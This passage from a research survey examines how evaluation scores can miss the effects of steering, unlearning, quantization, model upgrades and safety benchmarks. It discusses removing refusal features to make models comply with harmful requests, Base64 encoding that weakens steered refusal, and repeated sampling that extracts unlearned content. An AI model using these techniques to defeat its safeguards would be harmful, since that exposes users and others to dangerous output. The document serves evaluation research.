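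Perplexity was a sensitive measure of efficacy in this design. It rose substantially on the toxic tweets and less on the harmless tweets in White-Aligned English. Part of the rise on harmless tweets probably occurred because the methods were trained on online comments but tested on tweets.

This kind of perplexity doesn't measure the text a model generates, so researchers evaluate that text with automatic toxicity scores, which existing methods can improve effectively. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* questions whether improving these scores further would also reduce toxicity as people judge it. The paper recommends separate test sets for different kinds of toxicity and comparisons of loss across topics and dialects, though it calls such comparisons imperfect.

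Recent evaluations of steering measure more kinds of side effect. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) introduces SteerScope, which measures efficacy alongside language quality, task capabilities, and safety and reliability. Some steering methods outperform a plain written instruction on existing benchmarks, but on both models in this study, none was more effective than the instruction without also causing greater side effects. This result depends on how SteerScope combines the side effects into a single score, so different weights might change it.

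### Steering at one fixed strength

The usual way to steer a model is to add a vector to its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it runs. If $h$ is the activation at some layer, steering replaces it with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ its strength. One common method, Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), takes $v$ from the average difference in activations between prompts with desirable and undesirable answers. Another, Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), changes selected parts of the model that carry information about the behaviour.

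Early evaluations often relied on multiple-choice questions or on reading a few outputs. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) proposed that evaluations should use open-ended text, take account of the model's probabilities, allow comparison between behaviours, and include the unsteered model as a baseline.

In one example, Llama 2 7B Chat was steered to accept correction from people and then asked to authorise a change to a more formal tone. When the prompt offered "yes" and "no" as options, the model chose "yes". Without the options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation. A multiple-choice test would have counted the steering as a success, even though the effect did not carry over to conversation.

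The opposite error, where the sampled answer hides a real change, also occurred. After steering towards short-sighted choices, the model still wrote that it would rather wait a year for a better car than have a new one now. But at the deciding word, "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, whereas in the unsteered model "immediate" was not among the ten most likely words. The steering had changed the model a good deal, and another random draw could have produced the short-sighted answer. These single examples show that both errors are possible, but not how common they are.

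In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) test steering under conditions closer to deployment. They choose the steering strength once, on separate data, and keep it fixed. Each method must pass three gates, which test control of the behaviour, preservation of general ability, and robustness to changes in the prompt's form. For robustness, they calculate retention, the average probability of the intended answer under stress divided by its average on plain questions.

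The table shows their results for refusal. One stress condition was Base64, which encodes the question as a string of letters and digits.

| Model and method | Probability, no steering | Probability, steering | Probability, steering and Base64 | Mean retention | Worst retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, CAA | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.920 | 0.662 |
| Llama-2-7B, ITI | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.872 | 0.662 |
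| Llama-2-13B, CAA | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.949 | 0.640 |
| Llama-2-13B, ITI | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.976 | 0.653 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CAA | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.881 | 0.758 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ITI | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.918 | 0.754 |
| Gemma-7B, CAA | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.951 | 0.828 |
| Gemma-7B, ITI | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.922 | 0.719 |

Steering raised the probability of the intended answer in all eight combinations of method (CAA or ITI) and model. All eight still failed the control gate, which requires a high enough score, a large enough gain and stable results. The general ability gate is based on average accuracy across four standard benchmarks. CAA passed it in all four models and ITI failed it in all four, so in this case an aggregate score did reveal a side effect.

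Mean retention can hide failures because gains under some prompts offset losses under others. ITI on Llama-2-13B has the highest mean retention, yet Base64 encoding reduced the probability of the intended answer from 0.75 to 0.49. Giving the model a role to play raised that probability from 0.75 to 0.88, which offset much of the loss in the mean. Ding and colleagues therefore judge robustness by the worst case.

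Worst-case retention can also mislead. CAA on Gemma-7B is the only combination that passed the robustness gate, although its probability under Base64 was 0.48, lower than the 0.51 of two combinations that failed. It lost a smaller share because steering had achieved less to begin with. All the Base64 results are also close to 0.5, about what a model would get by guessing between two options, and a model that can't read the encoded question would have to guess with or without steering. Retention compares the steered model only with itself, so it can't show how much of the loss is a failure of steering.

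The benchmark consists entirely of multiple-choice questions, so it also falls short of the first requirement that Pres and colleagues set.

### Broken text and misleading safety scores

Strong steering can damage a model so badly that it writes nonsense. An automatic judge still has to label the nonsense as safe or unsafe, so the safety score may change even though the model has not adopted the targeted behaviour.

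Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, studied this with sparse autoencoders. These networks rewrite a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that changing a few relevant features will alter one behaviour without affecting others. To test this, Luo and colleagues removed features associated with refusal and measured how often the model then complied with harmful requests. They counted an answer as compliance only if a judge rated it unsafe and it passed an automatic coherence check.

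With 1,600 features removed from Gemma-2-9B, 22% of its answers were judged both unsafe and coherent. With 3,200 removed, the share fell to 9%, and only 31% of all answers were coherent. A person then read 30 answers from the second setting that the judge had called unsafe but the coherence check had found incoherent. This single reader found that all 30 were broken text and that none gave meaningful help with a harmful request. Without the check, these answers would have counted as successes for the intervention.

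A coherence check is not always enough. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, with 1,600 features removed, the first judge classed 47.7% of answers as coherent harmful compliance. A second judge, which checks whether answers carry out the harmful request, classed 0.8% as doing so. Both figures exclude text that failed the coherence check. Compared with ordinary steering of similar size, removing the features also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 44 to 50 percentage points.

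Someone relying only on the first judge would wrongly conclude that the intervention had made the model dangerous, while someone relying only on the second might take the 0.8% as evidence of a safe model, when the model had lost much of its ability to reason. The disagreement was specific to this intervention. The judges gave 42.3% and 36.3% for ordinary steering of the same model, and 35.5% and 34.7% for feature removal in Llama-3.1-8B, which used the same source of prompts.

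General ability scores can also miss damage to a model. As a control, Luo and colleagues removed 1,600 random features from Gemma-2-9B. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.7% to 1.4%, and coherent compliance with harmful requests was only 1.5%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 68.1%, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 70.0% to 38.3%. This may be because a mathematics problem takes several steps, and one slip can spoil the answer.

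Perplexity sometimes reveals this kind of breakdown. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tracks the cross-entropy of steered answers, the logarithm of their perplexity. When one method steered towards honesty, cross-entropy rose at high strengths while the answers stayed about the same length. When the same method steered towards compassion, high strengths lengthened the answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. Cross-entropy and answer length are general measurements that take little compute, and both respond to excessive steering without any test of the targeted behaviour.

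As a precaution, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) first finds how far it can steer each behaviour without degrading the text. It then increases the steering strength within that range and measures how quickly every other behaviour changes. The results form a table with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each affected behaviour. The paper notes that a side effect can appear only in prompts that give the affected behaviour a chance to occur, so how common such prompts are matters for side effects as well as for the target behaviour.

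### Equal divergence and unequal effects

Researchers often want a single number for how much steering has changed a model, and the KL divergence from the unsteered model is a natural choice. When the steering strength $\alpha$ is small, the divergence grows roughly with $\alpha^2$, while the effect on behaviour usually grows roughly with $\alpha$. Halving $\alpha$ therefore usually halves the effect, roughly, but cuts the divergence to about a quarter, so a very small divergence can accompany a change in behaviour that users would notice.

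The divergence also combines the intended change with any other changes. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares steering vectors at strengths that all produce the same KL divergence. In a LLaMA and a Qwen model, a vector close to the direction that best detects truthfulness in the activations had only 13% to 27% of a reference vector's effect on truthfulness. The gap persisted when the study varied the common divergence over a sixteen-fold range.

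Two steered models can be equally far from the original by this measure even when one is four to eight times as successful as the other. The gap depends on the model and the behaviour. The share was 61% to 72% in Gemma and 76% to 105% for steering towards positive or negative sentiment.

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, divides the divergence by the size of the effect:

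$$\widetilde{K} = \frac{K}{E}$$

Here $K$ is the average KL divergence between the unsteered and steered predictions for the next token. $E$ is the average size of the change in the model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. $E$ includes any change in the output, wanted or not, so a low $\widetilde{K}$ does not mean that the steering achieved its purpose. Dividing $K$ by $E$ also does not fully remove the influence of the steering strength $\alpha$. For weak steering, $K$ grows with $\alpha^2$ and $E$ with $\alpha$, so their ratio still grows with $\alpha$. Comparing two vectors by $\widetilde{K}$ is therefore fair only if their effects are of similar size.

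Duan used properties of sparse features to predict which ones would steer cleanly, then tested the predictions on new text. He measured side effects by KL divergence and, more finely, by counting how many other features moved by more than a set amount, both per unit of effect. In Gemma-2-2B, the features he expected to be clean and those he expected to be messy had the same mean KL divergence, 0.001. The count was 0.433 for the first group and 0.450 for the second. This difference was statistically significant but small, and the groups' effects were not perfectly matched in size.

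In GPT-2-small, the KL divergence divided by the effect separated the clean group from the messy one more decisively than the count of moved features did ($p = 0.000001$ against $p = 0.02$). A single distributional score can therefore detect side effects better than a more detailed measure in one model and miss them in another. Duan's two measures concern internal features and next-token predictions, so neither shows whether a user would notice anything wrong.

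### Unlearning and the single most likely answer

Most evaluations of unlearning use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token and so gives one fixed answer per prompt. This makes the results easy to reproduce, but it misses the less likely answers the model could generate.

Suppose the company with the drug-advice problem wants its assistant to forget the name of a website that sells prescription drugs without a prescription. After unlearning, the assistant starts its answer with "I don't know" 90% of the time and with the name 10% of the time. Greedy decoding always gives "I don't know", so the measured leakage is zero. In normal use, answers are sampled, and someone who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting the name.

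The greedy score would also stay at zero if further training cut the 10% to 0.1% or raised it to 45%, because the score changes only when the name becomes the most likely answer. A judge's cut-off causes the same problem, but here the information is lost before the answer is judged.

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. With greedy decoding, the unlearning appeared to have worked. They then sampled many answers to each question, counted those that contained the relevant keyword, and used the count to calculate an upper bound on the probability that the next answer would leak. The bound was above 10% for 38% of the questions.

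An upper bound is not an estimate, and how close it lies to the true probability depends on the number of samples. If none of $n$ answers leaks, the bound with 95% confidence is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

which is 26% for 10 answers and 0.3% for 1,024. A high bound from a small sample may only mean that the evaluator hasn't looked hard enough. The advantage is that the evaluator can make a definite claim about the risk, which one greedy answer can never support.

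A second experiment used TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors whose details a model first learns and then has to forget. Answers were scored by their overlap with the true answer. For a single question, Scholten and colleagues drew 1,024 answers from models that had undergone different kinds of unlearning. Some pairs of methods had identical scores under greedy decoding but very different spreads of sampled answers. For two older methods, the greedy score matched the average of the sampled answers, so it was a fair measure of average leakage. But the sampled answers varied considerably around that average, and the greedy score did not show this variation.

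For use during development, they propose a score that adds twice the standard deviation to the mean. If an answer either leaks or does not, with probability $p$ of leaking, the score is

$$p + 2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

A leak in one answer out of 100 gives a score of about 0.21, so the score is very sensitive to rare leaks. It is less useful when leaks are common. A model that leaks a fifth of the time scores 1.0, and so does a model that leaks every time, because the second model's answers don't vary. Readers also need to see the mean and standard deviation separately.

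*Leak@k* (2025) argues that averaging leakage over single answers still understates the risk from a persistent user. Suppose two models are tested on the same 100 questions. The first leaks each answer 1% of the time, while the second always leaks one answer and never leaks the other 99. Average leakage is 1% for both. If attempts are independent, an answer with leak probability $p$ leaks at least once in $k$ attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. After 100 attempts at each question, the first model will have leaked about 63 answers and the second only one.

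The paper also gives an example of how a model can produce a sensitive answer even when the answer's first token is unlikely. Once the model happened to produce that token, it gave the following tokens much higher probabilities, because making the first token unlikely had not removed the rest of the answer from the model.

Scholten and colleagues reduce leakage by training the model to vary its answers less on the topics it should forget. *Leak@k* criticises this, arguing that good unlearning should keep the answers varied while never producing the sensitive content. In Scholten and colleagues' experiments, however, an additional training term preserved variety on unrelated questions. Answers on the forgotten topics do become nearly fixed, but this seems tolerable if those answers are harmless.

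The same gap appears in safety tests. Scholten and colleagues put 100 harmful requests to three small models, and the sampled answers were on average more toxic than the greedy ones. The greedy score is the right one for a service that uses greedy decoding, but most services sample their answers, and anyone who runs an open model can choose the decoding setting.

Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that even thousands of samples cover only the prompts in the test. More generally, scores based on outputs can miss differences in internal robustness. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) deliberately built models that were internally less robust than a safe model but matched its outputs in their tests.

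## Pairs of models with similar scores and different answers

Developers often replace a model with a version that should behave much the same, such as a compressed copy or the next release. Researchers study these replacements with paired comparisons, counting the flips as well as the net change in score.

These studies show how much a model's answers can change while its score hardly moves. They can't show how often a score fails to reflect a safety intervention, because compression and general upgrades don't aim to change one particular behaviour. Most of the studies also test capability, with exam questions, mathematics or programming, rather than safety.

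### Compressed copies and their originals

The usual way to compress a language model is quantization, which stores its weights (the numbers it learned in training) with fewer bits. A weight normally takes 16 bits. Four bits allow only 16 values, so the software spaces 16 values evenly over the range of a group of weights and rounds each weight to the nearest one. If the group runs from −0.8 to 1.2, the values are 0.133 apart, and a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.53. A model with 8 billion weights shrinks from 16 gigabytes to a little over 4, but almost every weight then has a small error.

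Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, proposed counting flips to measure how compression changes a model. They compared Llama 2 and Yi chat models with copies made by six quantization methods, on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning. Accuracy stayed within about 2% of the original's, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped. Only one method, which used 8 bits for weights and 16 for activations, caused almost no flips. When they removed more and more of a model's last layers, accuracy barely changed, but the number of flips rose almost linearly.

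Random errors correct about as many answers as they spoil, even though a right answer to a four-option question can go wrong in three ways and a wrong answer can become right in only one. Dutta and colleagues attribute this balance to the model's confidence. An answer changes easily when the two most likely options have similar probabilities, which is more common when the model is wrong. In Llama 2 70B, one 4-bit method changed 5.0% of the right answers on MMLU and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

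Suppose the original model gets 60% of the questions right. The copy gets 3.0% of all questions wrong that the original got right, and it replaces the original's wrong answer with a different one on another 5.3%. If a third of those replacements are right by chance, the copy gains 1.8%. Its score is only 1.2 points lower, although 4.8% of the answers have switched between right and wrong. In practice, the gains and losses are usually closer to equal, because the remaining options are not equally likely and more than a third of the replacements are right.

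Many flips therefore occur on questions where the original model's top answers were nearly tied, which could be a reason to discount them. Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough when the benchmark closely resembles the intended use. But when they tested the copies on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, with GPT-4 as the judge, those with many flips did significantly worse than the originals. With so few conversations and only one automatic judge, this is modest evidence that flips can reveal damage that multiple-choice accuracy misses.

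### Narrow tests of compressed copies

Many people check a quantized model by measuring its perplexity on ordinary text. Perplexity allows the same cancellation as accuracy, because higher probabilities for some tokens can offset lower probabilities for others. It also averages over text in which most words are common.

In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) tested a narrow ability, defining rare English words, in 27 models with 0.35 billion to 14 billion weights. They tested the models at several levels of compression, down to about 2.6 bits per weight. Each model wrote a one-sentence definition of each of 429 words, such as "recondite", and software checked the definitions against lists of acceptable synonyms. In a separate test, the models had to write sentences that included the words. The table compares two models whose perplexity rose by almost the same proportion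 at the strongest compression.

| | Granite-4.0-H-1B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in perplexity | 47.6% | 44.7% |
| Correct definitions, original | 84% | 90% |
| Correct definitions, compressed | 48% | 87% |
| Relative loss of definitions | 43.6% | 3.6% |
| Target word included, original | 91% | 95% |
| Target word included, compressed | 89% | 91% |

Compression raised perplexity by nearly half in both models, a clear sign of damage, but one suffered a severe loss of definitions and the other almost none. The models differ in size and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate a cause. It does show that a given rise in perplexity doesn't determine how much of a particular ability a model has lost.

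The compressed Granite model still used words it could no longer define. The original model correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. The compressed model replied that "dirge" was not a recognised English word, yet wrote a sentence about taking a dirge through Europe. A test that only checked whether the word appeared would have counted that sentence as a success.

General scores can miss this loss because rare words make up little of ordinary text, not because gains cancel it out. In the Granite model, 179 definitions flipped from right to wrong and only 21 from wrong to right, so the average score on the rare words fell steeply. A vocabulary test can also miss the damage if its words are too common. When Singh and colleagues compressed a smaller Granite model to about 3 bits, it lost 47.3% of its rare-word definitions but only 2.9% of its common-word definitions, a drop that could easily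 be due to chance.

Milder compression did much less harm. The standard 4-bit version preserved the definitions in every model with at least a billion weights. Perplexity is also very good at detecting complete breakdown. It rose from 9 to 21,797 in one unusable copy of Qwen2.5-3B.

Tests of social bias are more closely related to safety. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) counts how often answers switch between biased and unbiased after quantization. It breaks the counts down by social group because for some groups most of the switches go in one direction. Singh and colleagues summarise results for 50 quantized models on 13 bias datasets, in which up to 21% of answers switched while the aggregate bias score stayed the same.

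A bias score can also improve because a model declines to answer too often. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026) covers 50 combinations of model and quantization method. Biased answers became less frequent in 26 of them, but in 20 of those 26 the model also declined to answer too often. For one small model, SmolLM2 1.7B, the rate of biased answers fell by 15 points while excessive refusals increased, so someone who looked only at the bias score would have concluded that quantization made the model fairer.

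### Divergence from the original

Counting flips requires items with right and wrong answers, while computing the KL divergence from the original model requires only some text and the two models' probabilities. Dutta and colleagues found that the two measures ranked compressed models almost identically on MMLU, with a rank correlation of 0.981.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) studies how divergence translates into changed output in 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models. It counts the positions in a text where the model's most likely next token changes, whether or not an answer becomes wrong. This is a finer measure than counting flips between pass and fail.

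The best predictor was the total variation distance, which at each position is

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v |p(v) - q(v)|$$

where $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ are the probabilities that the original and the copy give to token $v$. The share of changed tokens was typically 1.05 times the average total variation, and the ratio lay between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. An average of 0.05 therefore means that the most likely token changes at roughly one position in twenty.

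KL divergence has no such fixed conversion. For small changes, the share of changed tokens grows with the square root of the divergence, but evaluators average the divergence over the text without taking the root first. Suppose one copy has a divergence of 0.0025 at each of 100 tokens, and another has 0.25 at one token and zero at the rest. Both average 0.0025, but the square roots add up to 5 for the first copy and 0.5 for the second, so the first should change about ten times as many tokens.

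This matters when people compare figures from different reports. Felicio paired copies of different models, measured on different texts, whose shares of changed tokens differed by at least 10%. The copy with the lower KL divergence had changed more tokens in 10.8% of the pairs, and the copy with the lower total variation had done so in 1.3%. When the model and the text were the same, the copy with the lower KL had changed more tokens in only 0.2% of pairs, so KL works well for comparisons within a single report. The study did not test fine-tuning in general, which accounts for a large share of safety interventions, and Felicio cautions that the conversion may not hold there.

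No measure of distance shows whether the changes are improvements. Felicio gives the example of two copies of Gemma-3-4B that were pruned (had some of their weights set to zero) in different ways. Both had the same divergence on the GSM8K mathematics problems and changed nearly the same share of tokens, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

Nikolić and colleagues found the same pattern across 28 quantized copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a programming model. They tested the copies on tasks including coding, mathematics, tool use and instruction following. The table shows how strongly the KL divergence correlated with the results, for all copies and for those closest to the original.

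| KL divergence correlated with | Qwen3.6 copies | Devstral copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, all copies | −0.72 | −0.86 |
| Average score, closest copies | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| Number of flips, closest copies | +0.94 | +0.55 |
| Share of flips that were improvements, closest copies | −0.14 | −0.41 |

Over the whole range, higher divergence correlated with a lower score, mainly because heavily compressed copies were both very different and much worse. Among the closest copies, divergence still correlated with the number of flips but had no statistically significant relation to the score or the share of improvements.

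The lack of correlation with the score is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because Nikolić and colleagues chose their cut-off for "close" so that the correlation would not be significant. They repeated the analysis with copies that kept at least 99% of the original's score and again found little correlation (−0.07 and −0.23). But correlations shrink when the scores are nearly equal, and a moderate correlation could go undetected with about 20 copies.

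A test on single prompts avoids that problem. For each programming problem that exactly one of two copies solved, they predicted that the copy with the lower divergence on that prompt had solved it. The prediction was right in 42% to 49% of cases, no better than chance.

### When divergence is more sensitive than accuracy

For some purposes, a distributional score is a better detector than a benchmark. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, wanted compressed copies that behave just like the original, and they call benchmarks "a blunt instrument" for judging this. They use the expected acceptance rate, which is the average overlap between the two models' probabilities:

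$$\mathrm{EAR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_v \min\big(p_i(v),\,q_i(v)\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of token positions. This is 1 minus the average total variation, apart from a shortcut that keeps only the most likely tokens. Helcig and colleagues generally require at least 0.99 to call a copy "distribution-lossless".

Two 4-bit copies of Llama-3.3-70B kept 99.9% and 99.5% of the original's benchmark performance. Their acceptance rates were only 0.954 and 0.962, so their probabilities differed from the original's by more than the benchmark results suggest.

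Results for the smaller Qwen3-8B show that such differences can affect users. One copy, with an average of 5.70 bits per weight, stayed close to the original's probabilities and kept 99.3% of its benchmark performance. A more heavily compressed copy, at 4.72 bits, scored slightly higher, at 100.3% of the original's performance. But it wrote 2.2% more reasoning tokens than the original when solving GSM8K problems, a difference far too consistent to be chance, while the 5.70-bit copy wrote no more than the original. Longer reasoning takes more time and costs more money, which accuracy scores do not measure.

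These findings are consistent with those of Nikolić and colleagues. Divergence from the original model uses the probabilities at every token, so it can detect almost any kind of change, including changes that leave every answer correct. For the same reason, a single value could reflect different wording, longer reasoning or a new willingness to give dangerous advice. Benchmark accuracy does show whether a model has become better or worse, but only on the questions in the benchmark.

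Helcig and colleagues found that accuracy falls roughly in proportion to the KL divergence, even for copies close to the original. This seems to conflict with the other study, but both results can be true. If the loss is proportional to the divergence, copies with a very small divergence lose very little accuracy, and ordinary variation between runs can hide which lost more, as with the two Qwen3-8B copies.

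A company that wants a cheaper copy of its assistant can use low divergence as a measure of how well the copy preserves the original's behaviour, but an average can hide a large change on a small share of prompts. Suppose a copy gives completely different answers to the 1% of prompts about prescription drugs and is identical to the original on the rest. If all answers are equally long, its acceptance rate is exactly 0.99, and it would pass as distribution-lossless.

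### Upgrades to a new version

Companies that build on a commercial model must switch to a new version when the vendor withdraws the old one. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) studied three such upgrades: from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and directly from GPT-5.4 to Sol. The study used 900 items: 500 from SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge), 100 from the hard part of Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) and 300 from IFBench (following exact instructions). Each model answered every item 50 times with the same settings, for 135,000 answers in total.

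They classed an item as reliably better or worse only if the share of correct answers changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant in Fisher's exact test. This test calculates how likely such a difference would be if both models had the same chance of answering correctly. Because hundreds of tests will produce some false alarms, Xu and Wu applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items to 5%. A fall from 40 correct answers out of 50 to 25 would count, whereas a fall from 35 to 25 would meet the 20-point threshold but fail the significance test.

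| Upgrade | Test | Change in score (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
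| GPT-5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

In all nine comparisons, some items got reliably better and others got reliably worse. The largest rise in score was 7.3 points on Omni-MATH, where 6.0% of the items got reliably worse. On IFBench, the direct upgrade from GPT-5.4 to Sol lowered the score by only 2.0 points, although 24.0% of the items reliably changed. In every comparison, however, more than half of the items were stable (equivalent to within 20 points).

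To check for false alarms, Xu and Wu pooled the two models' 100 answers to each item, reassigned them to the models at random and repeated the whole classification 1,000 times. This "permutation null" shows what the method would find if the models were equally good on every item. The method found no changed items in at least 95% of the repetitions. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure nearly guarantees this outcome when nothing has changed, so the check confirms that the method works but adds little evidence. Some of the flagged items may still be false alarms, but far too few to explain the table.

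The 20-point threshold had little effect on the results. Lowering it to 10 points raised the share of changed items by at most two points in any comparison, because 50 runs are rarely enough to confirm a change smaller than 20 points. Real changes of 5 or 10 points on single items would mostly have gone undetected.

The percentages apply to benchmarks chosen for having questions that these models sometimes get right and sometimes get wrong. Xu and Wu screened 11 benchmarks for items that at least one model answered correctly between 10% and 90% of the time. They left out MMLU-Pro because only 2 of 30 sampled items qualified. A benchmark full of questions that the models always get right or always get wrong would show fewer changes. Xu and Wu also queried the models one after another over two weeks, so a temporary fault in the service could look like a difference between versions, though it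 would have to be large to move items by 20 points.

The size of the drop in IFBench score between GPT-5.5 and Sol depended on the scoring rule. The strict score, which checks each answer exactly as the model wrote it, fell from 64.6% to 60.7%. The loose score, which removes certain differences in surface format before checking, fell by only 0.04 points. Nearly all of the strict score's decline therefore came from differences in exact format, which could break a program that reads the answers automatically but which a person might not notice.

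### One run or many

Most evaluations run each item once per model. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) examined what this misses by having small open models answer 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each. It compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points for Llama and 2.8 for Qwen, but Llama 3.1 did worse than Llama 3 in physics, and Qwen 3 did worse than Qwen 2.5 in law.

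Cacioli identified changed questions with the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has changed by more than a questionnaire's measurement error. For the Llama pair, Cacioli compared these questions with the flips in a single run in which each model gave its most likely answer. The single run showed no flip on 179 of the 425 changed questions (42%), and 83 of its 329 flips (25%) were on questions classed as unchanged. Cacioli describes the second result as wrongly flagging 25% of unchanged questions, but 83 is only about 5% of the unchanged questions.

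The 42% is a rough figure. Cacioli classed a question as changed if the two versions differed by at least two correct answers out of ten. A question that both versions answer correctly half the time would show a difference that large about half the time by chance. The paper also gives inconsistent totals for the Llama pair, 426 changed questions in one place and 591 in another. In the Qwen pair, the number of questions that became worse was within the range expected by chance under Cacioli's permutation test.

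Xu and Wu provide firmer evidence, because they had 50 answers per item and a stricter test. They picked one answer at random from each model for every item and looked for flips. Of the 457 reliable changes across the nine comparisons, 207 appeared as flips in the right direction, 18 appeared as flips in the wrong direction and 232 did not appear as flips. Another 171 flips were on items that had not reliably changed. When a model's answers vary from run to run, flips in one run are therefore a poor guide to which items have changed.

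However, more runs can't make up for too few questions. The SuperGPQA sample contained four questions on military science, and accuracy on them fell from 54.5% with GPT-5.4 to 27.0% with GPT-5.5. With 50 answers to each question, the fall on those four is clear, but four questions provide very little evidence of either model's accuracy across the subject.

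## Re-analyses of safety benchmarks item by item

A paired comparison shows which answers differ between two models. With results from a hundred models or more, researchers can also compare the questions. If mostly the same models pass two questions, the questions probably test something similar. Several recent studies use such patterns to work out what a combined safety score measures and which differences between models it averages away.

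### Item response theory

Psychologists use item response theory to analyse exams. It estimates how difficult each item is and how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones, together with the underlying ability of each test-taker. In safety research the test-takers are models, and passing an item usually means giving the safe answer. In a common version, the probability that model $m$ passes item $j$ is

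$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_m-b_j)}}$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's position on the underlying trait, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty and $a_j$ is its discrimination. A model whose trait equals the difficulty passes half the time. A model one unit higher passes 73% of the time if the discrimination is 1, and 95% of the time if it is 3. When one trait can't explain the results, researchers add others, and an item may then have a separate discrimination for each trait. The traits are statistical summaries of how models differ, and researchers name them afterwards by looking at which items depend on them.

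### What goes into the total

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. They estimated a trait for each benchmark, then used the 134 models with complete results to search for common traits behind the eight. One common trait explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three 77%. They called the three traits refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Their statistical criteria gave conflicting results about the third, so they treat only the existence of at least two common traits as robust.

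Refusal strictness is the hardest behaviour to track with a combined score. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench test whether models refuse harmful requests, and their scores correlate at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful. It correlates negatively with both (−0.67 to −0.77), because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. If retraining makes a model refuse 10 percentage points more of the requests in each of HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, and 20 points more of those in OR-Bench-Hard, the gains cancel the loss and the unweighted average of the three scores stays the same.

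Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how well 25 items, chosen to suit each model, reproduced the ranking of models by this plain average, and found a correlation of 0.79. When they reversed OR-Bench-Hard, so that refusing counted as a pass on all three benchmarks, the correlation rose to 0.96. The reversed average measures strictness more consistently, but it is a poor measure of what developers usually want, since a model could get full marks by refusing every request, including harmless ones. Reporting separate scores for harmful and harmless requests avoids this problem. Evaluators who combine them must decide how many unnecessary refusals are as bad as one harmful answer, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend that they justify this weighting openly.

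Some safety benchmarks also measure abilities that have little to do with safety. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit AI research organisation Ai2, applies item response theory to 100 models' responses to more than 34,000 questions from six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks. The analysis used no information about what each benchmark was meant to measure, and it found two main traits, which Ai2 calls general reasoning and safety. The table shows how strongly some of the benchmarks correlate with each trait. It omits signs because the direction of an estimated trait is arbitrary.

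| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general reasoning | Correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Compliance with harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.90 |
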